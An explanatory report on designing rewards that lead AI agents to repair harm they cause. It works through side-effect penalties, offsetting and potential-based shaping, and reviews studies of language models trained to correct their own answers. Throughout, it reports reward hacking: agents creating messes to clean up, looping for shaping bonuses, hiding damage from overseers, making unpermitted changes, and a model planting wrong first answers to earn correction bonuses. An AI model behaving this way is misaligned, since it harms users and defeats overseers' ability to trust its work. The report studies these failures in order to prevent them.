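# Rewarding AI agents for repairing the harm they cause: offsetting and other unwanted incentives

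## What it means to reward an agent for repairing its own harm

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task someone has given it by taking actions such as steering a robot, editing files, sending email or moving meetings. Along the way, it may damage something the task gave it no reason to touch. A repair incentive is any combination of rewards, penalties or rules that gives the agent a reason to repair such damage. The study of repair incentives grew out of research on how to keep agents from causing damage in the first place, and it borrows most of its vocabulary from that research.

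Current agents commonly make changes that users did not ask for. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave eleven language models 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and counted every change the user had not permitted. Agents made such changes in 15.2% of 2,211 runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. In one case, the user wanted a single meeting cancelled and the agent cancelled the whole recurring series. Much of the total came from ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked a question and any change counted as a violation. On unambiguous tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included an unpermitted change. The benchmark records only whether the agent had permission, not how much harm the change caused.

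An agent can cause harm even when every step looks safe at the time. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that installs a routine software update from the vendor's own server. An attacker has compromised the server, and the update enrols the machine in a botnet, a network of hijacked computers that attacks other systems. Prevention has failed by then, and someone has to repair the harm. Li and colleagues argue that human operators cannot do all of this work as agents multiply and gain autonomy, which leaves much of it to the agents.

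### The basic terms

Most research on the question uses reinforcement learning, a training method in which a program, called the *agent*, tries actions, receives a number after each one, and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring higher numbers. That number is the *reward*, and a designer sets it by writing a reward function. A *state* describes the agent and its surroundings at one moment. An *action* is one thing the agent can do in that state, and a *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions.

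Training pushes the policy towards the largest total reward over time, with later rewards counting for less. A reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γᵏ, where γ, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 three steps ahead is worth 7.29 now.

The *no-op* is the action of doing nothing. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) defines it as having the same effect as switching the agent off for one time step. Designers can compare the agent's conduct with the no-op, and they need some comparison of this kind to tell which changes the agent caused and which would have happened anyway.

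The same terms fit an agent built on a language model. Its state is the contents of a mailbox or a file system, its actions are clicks and commands, and its policy is the model. Reward, however, mostly affects the agent during training. A model in use normally behaves as past rewards trained it to, without tracking a running score, although some systems also score several candidate plans and carry out the best one. Rewarding an agent for repair therefore usually means training it on a reward function in which repair raises the total.

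### Side effects and the penalty for them

A side effect is a change the agent makes to its surroundings that its task does not require. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with two examples. In the first, an agent has to get from one point to another as quickly as possible, and a vase stands on the shortest path. The agent would break the vase by walking into it, but it could go around and arrive slightly later, so the broken vase is a side effect. In the second, the agent has to make an omelette, which requires breaking eggs, so the broken eggs are part of the task. Both changes are irreversible, so irreversibility alone does not make a change a side effect.

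A designer who expects that an agent might break a vase can write a penalty for breaking it. But *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) points out that the agent might also short out a socket or damage the walls, and that nobody can list every such disruption in advance. A reward function that covers only the task gives no value to anything else, so the agent will damage other things for even a tiny gain. A flat rule that the agent must never make its starting state unreachable is too strict. It would stop the agent from cooking an omelette its owner wants, because breaking eggs can't be undone.

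The usual compromise is to put a price on change:

total reward = task reward − β × deviation from the baseline

In the notation of Krakovna and colleagues, the agent receives r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁) at each time step t. Here r is the task reward for taking action a in state s, and s′ is the baseline, the state of the world with which the actual state is compared. The deviation measure d is a formula that measures how far apart the two states are, and β is the weight given to deviation relative to the task reward. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) found that this general form covers most proposals in the field.

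Some invented numbers show what β does. Suppose the agent loses 2 points of time by going around the vase and earns 50 points for making an omelette, and each broken object, vase or egg, counts as one unit of deviation, penalized once. The agent goes around the vase if β is above 2, and it cooks a two-egg omelette if 2β is below 50, so it does both things right when β is between 2 and 25. With a lower β it breaks the vase, and with a higher β it doesn't cook. In their experiments, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β from 0.1 to 300 and kept whichever performed best on a hidden score that represented the designer's true wishes. No such score is available outside a toy world, so a designer has to find the range by judgement and testing.

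The designer also has to choose how to measure deviation, which is awkward because the result can depend on how the environment is represented. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a spinning fan, which can count as a constant feature of a room or as a source of endless change, depending on how the designer represents the room.

Researchers have mainly considered three baselines. The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began. The initial inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing instead of taking its latest action.

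None of these describes how the world ought to be. An inaction baseline represents what happens by default and is used to filter out changes the agent did not cause. But "doing nothing" can be hard to define and is not always harmless. Lindner and colleagues mention an agent driving a car on a highway, where inaction would probably lead to a crash.

### Three ways to get repair

In this report, repair means an action that removes or reduces a harm the agent caused, such as gluing together a vase it broke.

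The most direct way to get an agent to repair its own harm is to give it a bonus in the reward function for removing a harm. Only an agent that has a harm to remove can earn the bonus, so one that breaks a vase and glues it back together can earn more reward than one that walks around it. The resulting pattern is a break-and-repair cycle, in which the agent causes a harm and then repairs it to collect the reward for the repair.

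A designer can instead impose a penalty that lasts as long as the harm does. With the initial inaction baseline, the penalty formula already works this way, because the broken vase counts as deviation at every step until the agent mends it. At one point per step, an agent that mends the vase after three steps loses 3 points, one that never mends it keeps losing a point per step, and one that never breaks it loses nothing. The agent therefore does best by not breaking the vase and worst by leaving it broken, with repair in between, provided the mended vase is as good as the old one. The stepwise baseline penalizes the agent only once, for the action that broke the vase, so mending it later does not reduce the penalty.

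The demand for repair can instead come from outside the reward function, as a duty that a developer, an operator or a legislature imposes and somebody enforces. Environmental law places such duties on polluters. For AI agents, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, comes fairly close, though its rules make repair possible more than they require it. Under these rules, a model should minimize side effects, "especially irreversible ones", prefer steps that are easy to reverse, back things up before taking steps that are not, and record how someone could undo what it did.

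A duty to repair harm carries no reward, so it gives the agent no reason to break things. It does require someone to notice the harm. And a developer who trains a model to obey the duty will probably do so by rewarding obedience, which can create the same incentive as a bonus for repairs.

### How a repair incentive fails

**Making fixable problems.** Amodei and colleagues imagined an office robot that earns reward for cleaning up messes and warned that "it may intentionally create work so it can earn more reward". Victoria Krakovna, the DeepMind researcher who led much of the work on side effects, told the podcast AXRP that an agent did something similar in an early version of a simulated test. It repeatedly put a vase on a conveyor belt and took it off again so that it could keep gaining from the rescue. That reward was for the task rather than for repair, but an agent has the same incentive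 whenever it can earn a reward again by recreating the problem.

An agent with a reason to fix things may also try to fix things outside its remit. In one family of tasks in *Task Success Is Not Enough*, the user asks for a reply to a customer's email about an outage, and the agent can overstep by also commenting on a linked internal ticket. Agents made unauthorised changes in 11.0% of runs in that family. They were not rewarded for repair, so the figure reflects how often they overreach without that incentive.

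Li and colleagues collected 1,130 comparisons between pairs of recovery plans and found that judges tended to favour fast, tightly targeted plans, even at the expense of thoroughness. But the judges often disagreed with one another (Cohen's kappa was 0.15, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so many people may still prefer a thorough repair.

If the baseline is a world in which the agent did nothing, success at the task is a deviation from it. Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, gives the example of an agent that rescues a vase, collects its reward, and then breaks the vase to get back to the default outcome. Researchers call this offsetting, which means moving the world back towards the baseline after changing it.

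Language-model agents can destroy good work even without a penalty formula. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, let agents reach a correct result, or handed them one, and then sent a message that falsely blamed that result for a later fault. One agent was told that a website's security certificate had caused an error. It removed the certificate's configuration and took down the site's secure connections, although it had already recognised that this would happen and that no replacement was available. The worst of the 14 models damaged correct work in 60.06% of runs. The cause here is deference to an accusation rather than the effect of a baseline, but a reward for fixing one's own faults could plausibly make the problem worse, since it would also reward acting on the accusation.

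### Why forbidding repair does not work

A designer who therefore forbids the agent to undo anything it has done would also block actions that people want. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that must open the front door to go to the store. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. Closing the door undoes the agent's own action, and any owner would want the agent to do it. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020) adds a driving agent that speeds up to reach its destination and then meets a red light with a pedestrian on the crossing. Braking reverses the acceleration. A ban on undoing would rule out both closing the door and braking, and it would leave the hijacked computer in its botnet.

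Krakovna's 2018 paper counted the removal of every incentive to offset as a merit of the stepwise baseline. By the time of the AXRP interview, Krakovna held that offsetting could be good or bad and that the stepwise baseline was the wrong choice because it blocked both kinds. Offsetting is bad when it reverses an effect that was part of the task's purpose, such as saving the vase, and good when it reverses an effect that was only a means, such as opening the door to get to the store. The distinction is easy to state for these examples but hard to write into a reward function, and Lindner and colleagues still called offsetting "an unsolved problem" in 2021.

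A designer who wants an agent to repair its harm therefore has to decide first how much to penalize a harm and how much, if at all, to reward a repair. The designer must then choose a baseline, which determines what counts as harm and whether the penalty ends when the harm does. The next step is to separate the side effects the agent should reverse from the results it should leave in place, and to limit its repairs to damage it caused. Finally, the designer has to test the agent, including in situations where it could increase its total reward by breaking something and then repairing it.

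## Setting the charge for harm and the reward for repair

Russell and Norvig (1995) gave the classic warning about rewarding an agent for cleaning up. In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their AI textbook, they considered scoring a vacuum cleaner by the amount of dirt it picks up in an eight-hour shift. A clever agent would score well by carrying dirt into the room every morning and vacuuming it up. In a later edition of the chapter, the agent cleans up the dirt, dumps it all on the floor and cleans it up again. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) describes a robot that punctures its own bag and collects the same dirt forever. The office robot of Amodei and colleagues, which makes work for itself, has the same kind of reward function, one that rewards cleaning but doesn't penalize making a mess.

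An agent that is rewarded for repairs can gain by causing harm and then repairing it. The obvious remedy is to charge the agent for the harm as well. Whether this works depends on the size of the charge and on how much of the harm is noticed by the overseer, the person or program that calculates the agent's reward. If the overseer sees every repair but misses some of the harm, the agent can still gain by causing harm and repairing it.

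### When a break-and-repair cycle pays

Suppose an agent can either work carefully, which scores zero, or break something and repair it later. The question is whether breaking and repairing scores above zero.

When the agent breaks the thing, it saves b, the time or effort that carelessness spares it. The overseer notices the harm with probability p and charges D for it, so the charge costs the agent pD on average. After k time steps the agent repairs the damage, at a cost of c. The overseer credits the repair with probability q and pays a bonus of B, so the repair brings in qB − c on average. That amount arrives k steps late, so discounting multiplies it by γᵏ. Altogether:

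value of one cycle = b − pD + γᵏ(qB − c)

If the result is above zero, training pushes the agent towards breaking things and repairing them.

In the simplest case, the agent gains nothing from carelessness and loses nothing by making the repair, so b and c are both 0. The charge and the bonus are 1 point each, the overseer misses nothing (p = q = 1), γ is 0.99, and the repair comes five steps after the breakage. Since 0.99⁵ is about 0.951, the cycle is worth −1 + 0.951, a loss of about 0.05. The charge works like a deposit, since the agent gets the point back when it mends the vase and loses only the amount discounted for the delay.

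If the overseer notices only half of the breakages but still credits every repair, the agent gains −0.5 + 0.951, or about 0.45 points, per cycle on average, because half the time it is rewarded for a repair without having been charged for the breakage. If the agent can start a new cycle every six steps indefinitely, its discounted gains add up to 0.45/(1 − γ⁶), or about 7.7 points.

Making the charge and the reward equal leaves little room for error. With b and c at zero, the agent gains from the cycle whenever p is below γᵏq, which is 0.951 here. An overseer who credits every repair but misses one breakage in twenty already lets the agent gain. Such a gap is likely because the agent benefits from making its repairs easy to see and its breakages hard to see. The same arithmetic would apply to a factory owner whom the state pays to clean up pollution.

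Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, trained agents on an extreme version of this imbalance. The agents had to cross a small grid to reach a goal. In one condition they earned a bonus for every step closer and lost nothing for moving away, like a repair bonus with p at zero. An agent could collect a discounted total of about 2 points by moving back and forth between two neighbouring squares, roughly as much as it could earn by reaching the goal. No agent learned the task in any of the 20 runs, and the trained agents moved in loops in almost every test. Agents that received only the task reward reached the goal in all final tests on the easier of the two maps and in 76% on the harder one.

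The agents in this experiment were small and moved around a nine-by-nine grid with nothing to repair, so the result is evidence about how easily training finds a cycle that earns reward, rather than about how a large model would treat a vase. But larger systems also exploit their rewards. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems reaching solutions their developers had not expected, including language models that game the signals used to train them.

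### Allowing for harm that nobody notices

One response is to raise the charge. *Punitive Damages* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) argues that, for deterrence, courts should ordinarily award damages above the harm only if the injurer has a significant chance of escaping liability. An overseer can apply this to an agent by dividing the charge by the probability of noticing the harm. If the overseer notices half of all breakages, D goes from 1 to 2, and the agent again loses 0.05 per cycle on average.

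This requires a good estimate of p for each kind of harm, not just an average across them. Suppose an overseer notices 90% of broken vases and 10% of corrupted files, and the designer uses the average, 50%, to set a charge of 2 points for either. The agent then loses about 0.85 points on each vase cycle and gains about 0.75 on each file cycle, so training steers it towards the file cycle. p also falls if the agent gets better at hiding damage after the designer has set the charge.

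The designer can lower the bonus instead. It must still be large enough to make repair worthwhile, which requires qB to exceed c, and small enough to keep the cycle from paying. Together, these conditions give a range:

c/q < B < [c + (pD − b)/γᵏ]/q

The range exists only if the expected charge, pD, is greater than b, the amount carelessness saves. The bonus has to lie between 0.2 and about 0.73 if half of breakages are noticed, the charge is 1, every repair is credited, carelessness saves nothing and the repair cost is 0.2. Objects differ in their repair cost and in the chance that a breakage goes unnoticed, so a single flat bonus will probably be too high for some of them.

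Limiting the number of repair bonuses reduces the damage but does not remove the incentive to cause it. Amodei and colleagues suggested capping rewards, and noted that the cap might have to apply to the total rather than to each time step. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which is about reward functions written by language models, points out that a one-time bonus cannot accumulate but can still change which course of action an agent prefers. An agent limited to one repair bonus per object would still gain 0.45 by breaking and repairing each vase in the building.

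It is safer to turn the bonus into a refund. The overseer then pays only for the repair of harm it has already charged for, and never pays more than the charge. The agent receives B with probability pq instead of q:

value of one cycle = b − pD + γᵏ(pqB − c)

When b is zero and B is no larger than D, this cannot rise above zero, however much the overseer misses. In the example where the overseer notices half of the breakages, the cycle loses about 0.02. But an agent that breaks something without being noticed has no reason to repair it, and admitting the breakage would only bring a charge.

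Economists have studied the same problem in law enforcement. Innes (1999), in *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement*, observed that firms that do not report their violations pay for a clean-up only when an authority catches them. Kaplow and Shavell analysed schemes in which people who report their own harmful acts face a definite penalty instead of the risk of one. An overseer could offer an agent similar terms. If an agent that stays silent has a 50% chance of a 1-point charge, the overseer can charge 0.5 points for a harm the agent reports and refund them after the repair. The agent then does better by reporting and repairing than by staying silent, as long as it loses less than 0.5 points by making the repair, and it still gains nothing by breaking things. Developers face the same problem in setting rewards for a language model that corrects its own answers.

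A full refund gives an agent little reason to be careful. An agent that can repair for free loses only about 0.02 by breaking something, reporting it and mending it, so it will break anything if doing so saves it more than that. The overseer should therefore keep part of the charge to cover the *interim loss*, which is what people lose between the moment of damage and full recovery.

### Charging for as long as the harm lasts

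A standing charge covers the interim loss directly. The agent loses h at every time step while the harm lasts, and it receives no bonus for ending it. The remedy in the later edition of *Intelligent Agents* uses a reward instead of a charge, giving the agent one point for each clean square of floor at each time step. An agent that dumps dirt on a clean square and leaves it there for five steps forgoes five points, and it earns nothing for cleaning up.

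If the agent never repairs the harm, it pays h + γh + γ²h and so on, which adds up to h/(1 − γ). With h at 0.1 and γ at 0.99, that is 10 points, so an agent that has already broken something does better to mend it if the repair costs less than 10. If it mends the thing after k steps:

value of one cycle = b − h(1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ) − γᵏc

The agent can gain from this cycle only through b, what it saves by being careless. If b is zero, the agent never gains, however many harms the overseer misses. With a free repair after five steps, the cycle loses about 0.49. If the overseer misses half of all harms, the average loss falls to about 0.25, and the agent also has less incentive to repair.

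The deposit is a special case of a standing charge. If the overseer notices everything, deducting 1 point for a breakage and returning it on repair penalizes the agent exactly as much as a standing charge of 0.01 per step. But if the overseer misses a breakage and then credits the repair, the deposit gives the agent unearned reward, whereas under a standing charge the agent only escapes a penalty.

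Standing charges also have weaknesses. Russell and Norvig conceded in 1995 that measuring how clean a floor is takes more than weighing the dirt. If the overseer can see only part of the room, the agent can stop the charge by hiding the damage, and it will do so whenever hiding the damage loses it less reward than repairing it. Amodei and colleagues describe a robot that is rewarded for an office free of messes and covers the messes with materials it cannot see through.

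The agent may also end the task early to avoid further charges. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* points out the opposite problem, that bonuses at every step can lead an agent to drag a task out. With four steps left and h at 0.1, the remaining charges come to about 0.39, so the agent will not make a repair that lowers its reward by 0.5, even if the damage will outlast the task by years. The designer can prevent this by charging for all the expected future harm when the task ends.

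A standing charge also adds up harm over time regardless of how it is spread. *Intelligent Agents* notes that a floor-cleaning agent that does a mediocre job all the time can achieve the same average cleanliness as one that cleans energetically but takes long breaks. Leaving discounting aside, the charge is the same for ten one-minute power cuts as for one ten-minute cut, though the people affected may much prefer one to the other.

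All of these schemes become less effective as carelessness saves more. The table gives the value of one cycle with free repair after five steps. Every repair is credited, subject to the refund rule where it applies.

| Scheme | Every harm noticed, b = 0 | Half noticed, b = 0 | Half noticed, b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge 1, bonus 1 | −0.05 | +0.45 | +0.75 |
| Charge 2, bonus 1 | −1.05 | −0.05 | +0.25 |
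| Charge 1, refund only what was charged | −0.05 | −0.02 | +0.28 |
| Standing charge of 0.1 per step | −0.49 | −0.25 | +0.05 |

A saving of 0.3 is enough to make breaking and repairing worthwhile for the agent under all four. The threshold is higher when the agent loses points by making a repair. If a repair loses it 1 point and the overseer notices everything, the standing charge deters the agent until b exceeds about 1.44. Above that, the agent breaks the thing and repairs it, because leaving it broken would lose it 10 points.

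This is sometimes the right outcome. A road crew that digs up a street to replace a pipe and then resurfaces it has broken and repaired something, and most people are glad it did. If h matches the harm to other people, a large b means that the temporary disruption is worthwhile. But designers will often set h too low, because the task reward includes what the agent saves by causing the damage, while the reward function leaves out the people who are harmed. Quick repairs make this worse. If the agent can repair something one step after breaking it, with no loss of reward for the repair itself, the total charge is only h, or 0.1 point. A designer who wants stronger deterrence then has to add a one-time charge that repair cannot cancel.

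### Potential-based shaping

Designers can also set a bonus so that an agent earns exactly nothing from a cycle of harm and repair. The method comes from *reward shaping*, which adds extra rewards to guide an agent while it learns. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) set out the conditions for doing this safely in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

Shaping had already gone wrong in 1998, when Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. Klassen (2016) quotes them in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on the 1999 paper.

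Klassen reduces the problem to a row of squares with a goal at the end. The agent gets 100 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point for each move. If the designer adds 3 points for every move forward, the agent gains 1 point each time it moves forward and then back, and without discounting it can repeat this until it has gained more than 100 points. If the designer also subtracts 3 points for every move back, the agent loses 2 points each time, as it did before any shaping.

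Potential-based shaping generalises this correction. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which is higher for better states. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If the potential is 0 when the vase is intact and −1 when it is broken, and γ is 0.99, the agent receives −0.99 for breaking the vase and +1 for mending it. It also receives 0.01 for every step on which the vase stays broken, because 0.99 × (−1) − (−1) = 0.01. If the agent mends the vase five steps after breaking it, it first loses 0.99, then receives 0.01 on each of the next four steps (0.039 in total after discounting), and finally receives 1 for the repair (0.951 after discounting). These discounted amounts add up to zero.

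The same cancellation happens on any path. The potential of each state along the way appears once with a plus sign, when the agent arrives, and once with a minus sign, when it leaves. Only the two ends remain:

F₀ + γF₁ + … + γᵀ⁻¹F_{T−1} = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Bahrpeyma (2026) writes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that single steps around a cycle may earn positive shaping rewards, but no policy can raise its total by looping.

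If the potentials are bounded, γᵀΦ(s_T) approaches zero as T grows. Every policy therefore receives the same total from shaping, −Φ(s₀), so the policy that was best without shaping is still best with it. In any state s, shaping lowers the long-run value of every available action by the same amount, Φ(s), so the ranking of the actions does not change. The 1999 theorem also shows that, without further assumptions about the environment, no other form of extra reward for moving between states is guaranteed to preserve the best policy.

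This guarantee is a problem for a repair incentive. Once the vase is broken, mending it earns 1 point immediately. Leaving it broken earns 0.01 at every step forever, which has a discounted total of 0.01/(1 − 0.99), also 1 point. Shaping therefore gives the agent no net reason to mend the vase. If mending uses up even 0.1 point, the best policy is to leave the vase broken, unless some other part of the reward function makes repair worthwhile. A charge of 0.01 per step while the vase stays broken would cancel the reward for leaving it broken and restore the incentive to mend it.

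Shaping can still help an agent discover a repair that another incentive already makes worthwhile. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning methods, shaping has the same effect as changing the agent's starting estimates of how good its actions are. Better estimates can speed up learning, and the agent then corrects them through experience. In the experiment by Khabibullaev and Dandekar, a potential based on the shortest open path to the goal raised success on the harder map from 76% to 93%. A potential based on straight-line distance, which ignored obstacles, brought no clear benefit.

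The usual way to keep the guarantee in tasks that end is to set the potential of every final state to zero. But then, if an agent ends the task with the vase still broken, the potential rises from −1 to 0 and the agent earns 1 point, as much as it would have earned by mending the vase.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured a similar effect on a map crossed by a line of lava. Stepping into the lava ended the run and removed the agent's negative potential, which gave it an immediate reward. Early in training, the agent died in the lava in 53.3% of runs with the straight-line potential, compared with 22.5% without shaping. Avoiding the lava was still the best policy, but the agent had to learn that through training.

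A designer could leave the potential at −1 if the task ends with the vase broken. In a 100-step task, unrepaired damage would then lower the agent's return by about 0.37 points, discounted to the start. This restores the agent's motive to repair the vase, but shaping is no longer guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged.

Making the rewards and charges cancel out does not guarantee that training works, either. On a version of the easier map where agents could see less of their surroundings, 3 of 10 runs with the shortest-path potential got stuck in loops and never learned. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the small rewards for staying away from the goal were responsible and reversed their sign, but 2 of 10 runs still failed, and the cause remains unknown.

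### Partial repair and harm beyond repair

Repairs are often incomplete, and a glued vase is rarely as good as a new one. A standing charge can account for this if it is proportional to the remaining damage, measured from 0 for intact to 1 for destroyed. Removing a fraction f of the damage is then worth f × h/(1 − γ) to the agent.

Suppose gluing the vase removes 80% of the damage but takes 2 points from the agent's reward, and having a professional restorer remove the rest would take another 5. With h at 0.1 and γ at 0.99, gluing is worth 8 points and restoration is worth 2, so the agent glues the vase and leaves the cracks. It still loses 0.02 points per step for them, so it is worse off than if it had been careful.

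Bonuses handle partial repair less well. An overseer who gives a flat bonus for any vase that looks whole rewards an 80% repair as much as a complete one. If the bonus is only for complete repair, an agent that could recover nine of ten deleted files has no reason to recover any of them. A bonus in proportion to the damage removed solves both problems, but the designer must also charge the agent at the same rate whenever damage returns. Otherwise the agent can mend the vase halfway, break it again and collect another half bonus, like the agents that were rewarded for each step towards the goal.

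If the harm cannot be repaired, a bonus for repair has no effect. A standing charge does not help after the harm either, because the agent incurs the same charge whatever it does next, and it gives the agent a continuing reason to hide the damage or end the task. A single charge of h/(1 − γ) at the moment of harm deters the agent just as strongly without giving it that reason.

Even that amount may be too low. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a permanent loss lowers the agent's return by only as much as 100 undiscounted steps of harm, and with γ at 0.9, by only as much as 10. If each step takes a second, an agent with γ at 0.99 treats a permanent loss as equivalent to less than two minutes of damage. The designer therefore has to base the charge on how bad the loss is for the people affected, rather than on the discounted sum.

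The agent often cannot be sure in advance whether a repair will work. With a standing charge of 0.1, a repair after five steps and no charge for the repair itself, the penalty for breaking the vase is 0.49 if the repair always succeeds. If one repair in twenty fails and leaves the damage in place permanently, the expected penalty is 0.95 × 0.49 + 0.05 × 10, or about 0.97. An agent that never saw a repair fail in training would act as if the penalty were about half as large as it is.

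## Language models trained to correct or report their own mistakes

Developers have trained language models with rewards for correcting their own wrong answers. These experiments give the most direct evidence on whether rewarding correction leads models to make more mistakes, because a program can score the first answer and the corrected one separately. If a model learned to make errors deliberately so that it could correct them, its first answers would get worse.

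### A bonus for the second attempt

Models that are asked to check their own work often make it worse. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems. After each solution, they told the model that it might contain an error and asked for a rewrite. The model got 52.6% of the problems right at the first attempt and 41.4% at the second. It changed 4.6% of its answers from wrong to right and 15.8% from right to wrong. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the second answer raised accuracy on both attempts but did not teach the model to correct its mistakes. A model can earn full reward on its training problems by getting the first answer right and leaving it unchanged.

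Their method, SCoRe, therefore adds a bonus for improvement. Each attempt earns r = 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the second attempt also earns α(r₂ − r₁), with α set to 10. The whole exchange then earns r₁ + r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁):

| First answer | Second answer | Total at α = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | 11 |
| Right | Wrong | −9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 |

The bonus adds α points when the model corrects a wrong first answer and subtracts α points when it changes a right answer to a wrong one. Each right answer also earns 1 point, so going from wrong to right scores 1 + α, while being right twice scores 2. Going from wrong to right therefore scores higher whenever α is above 1, and Kumar and colleagues recommend a value above 1. At α = 10, a model that already knew the answer would gain on average by deliberately answering wrong first if its chance of getting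 the second attempt right was above 2 in 11, or about 18%.

SCoRe raised accuracy on MATH from 52.6% to 60.0% at the first attempt and from 41.4% to 64.4% at the second. Much of the second gain came from leaving correct answers alone, since the trained model changed a right answer to a wrong one on only 1.4% of the problems and a wrong answer to a right one on 5.8%. Without the bonus, accuracy was still 60.0% at the first attempt but 62.6% at the second, so the bonus added 1.8 points to the second attempt with no visible loss at the first. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, first-attempt accuracy fell from 53.7% to 52.4%, a difference of two problems, while second-attempt accuracy rose from 56.7% to 64.6%.

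The bonus probably did no damage because it was not credited to the first answer. Training makes an answer more or less likely according to the reward credited to it, and Kumar and colleagues credited each attempt only with its own reward, which is equivalent to setting the discount factor γ to zero. The first answer therefore received 1 point if it was right and 0 if it was wrong, regardless of the second. Nothing directly rewarded a wrong first answer, although training on the second answer could still alter the first indirectly because the same network produces both.

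Crediting both answers with the total would have been much riskier. After training, the model corrected 14.5% of its wrong first answers and changed about 2.3% of its right ones to wrong ones. At those rates, a wrong first answer leads to an average total of 1.60 points and a right one to 1.74. Being right the first time would be worth about 0.15 points instead of a full point, and if the model corrected more than about 16% of its mistakes, training would start to favour making them. The model would not need to plan this, because it often makes mistakes unintentionally and training would reinforce those it went on to correct.

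Kumar and colleagues ran one test in which later rewards counted towards the first answer, with γ at 0.8. The model again stopped correcting itself. But α was only 1, so planting an error and then correcting it would have earned the first answer fewer points (0.8 × 2 = 1.6) than giving a right answer and keeping it (1 + 0.8 = 1.8). With α at 10, planting the error would have earned more, 8.8 points against 1.8.

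SCoRe also has a *KL penalty*, which penalizes the model for drifting from the base model, the model as it was before training. KL divergence measures this drift. It is the average, over the trained model's answers, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each answer has become, and it is zero if the two models behave alike. In the first of SCoRe's two stages, only the second attempt earns reward, and a KL penalty with a weight of 0.1 (on MATH) keeps the first attempt close to the base model's. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds the bonus, with a KL weight of only 0.01.

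This penalty would be a weak deterrent by itself. Suppose the base model gets a problem right half the time, and the trained model deliberately gets it wrong 99% of the time. The smallest KL divergence that allows this is about 0.64, which would reduce the model's reward by 0.06 points at the first-stage weight and 0.006 at the second-stage weight. A successful planted error would add 9 points. Crediting the two attempts separately seems to have protected the first answer far more than the KL penalty did.

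### When the exploit appeared

Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, trained models on a longer exchange. The model answers a question, writes the strongest case it can against that answer, judges whether the answer proposed in that challenge is right, and then gives a final answer. This is meant to teach the model when to change its answer under challenge and when to keep it.

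Abbasloo and Cheng reward a model for correcting a flawed first answer. They note that a model could exploit this by making its first answer worse so that there is always something to correct, and they write that "the exploit is real and has been observed in this codebase". They do not report how often it occurred, how large the effect was or which reward settings produced it, so the remark is good evidence that the exploit can happen but little evidence of how likely it is.

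Their training credits the first and final answers jointly with the whole return, so the totals matter here. The model gets 1 point for a correct first answer, 1 for a correct final answer and 0.4 for a correct ruling on the challenge. It loses 0.5 if it abandons a correct answer, or if it rejects a correct challenge and ends up wrong. The point for the final answer doubles if the first answer and the challenger's were both wrong, because the model then has to find the correct one unaided. In the table, the ruling is correct in the first three rows and wrong in the last two.

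| First answer | Challenger's answer | Final answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | 1 + 1 + 0.4 = 2.4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 2 + 0.4 = 2.4 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 1 + 0.4 = 1.4 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | −0.5 |

Under this reward, a model gains nothing by planting an error. At best it breaks even, and only if the challenge is wrong too. In training, the challenger reached the right answer in 38% of cases where the first answer was wrong. At that rate, a model that planted errors and always recovered from them would average about 2.0 points, compared with 2.4 for answering correctly and holding firm. The margin is not large, though. If the final point tripled instead of doubling, planting errors would average about 2.6 points and score higher than answering correctly.

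Another reward that Abbasloo and Cheng tried did favour planting errors. It paid only 0.5 for a right first answer and added 0.3 for a correction the model made by itself, so holding a right answer earned 1.9 points, while recovering after two wrong answers earned 2.7. After 150 training steps, first answers were right 70.6% of the time, compared with 71.0% under the reward in the table, a difference of one question in 327. This was a single short run, but it suggests that a model may take a while to learn to exploit this kind of incentive, if it ever does.

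Abbasloo and Cheng treat the exploit as something to check for in every training run. They first check whether first answers got worse. Averaged over nine benchmarks, first-answer accuracy rose from 53.3% to 55.6% for Qwen3-8B and from 27.0% to 36.9% for Gemma-2 9B. Because training raises accuracy anyway, the useful comparison is with models trained for accuracy alone, which reached 54.1% and 37.0%. Rewarding correction therefore did not noticeably lower first-answer accuracy.

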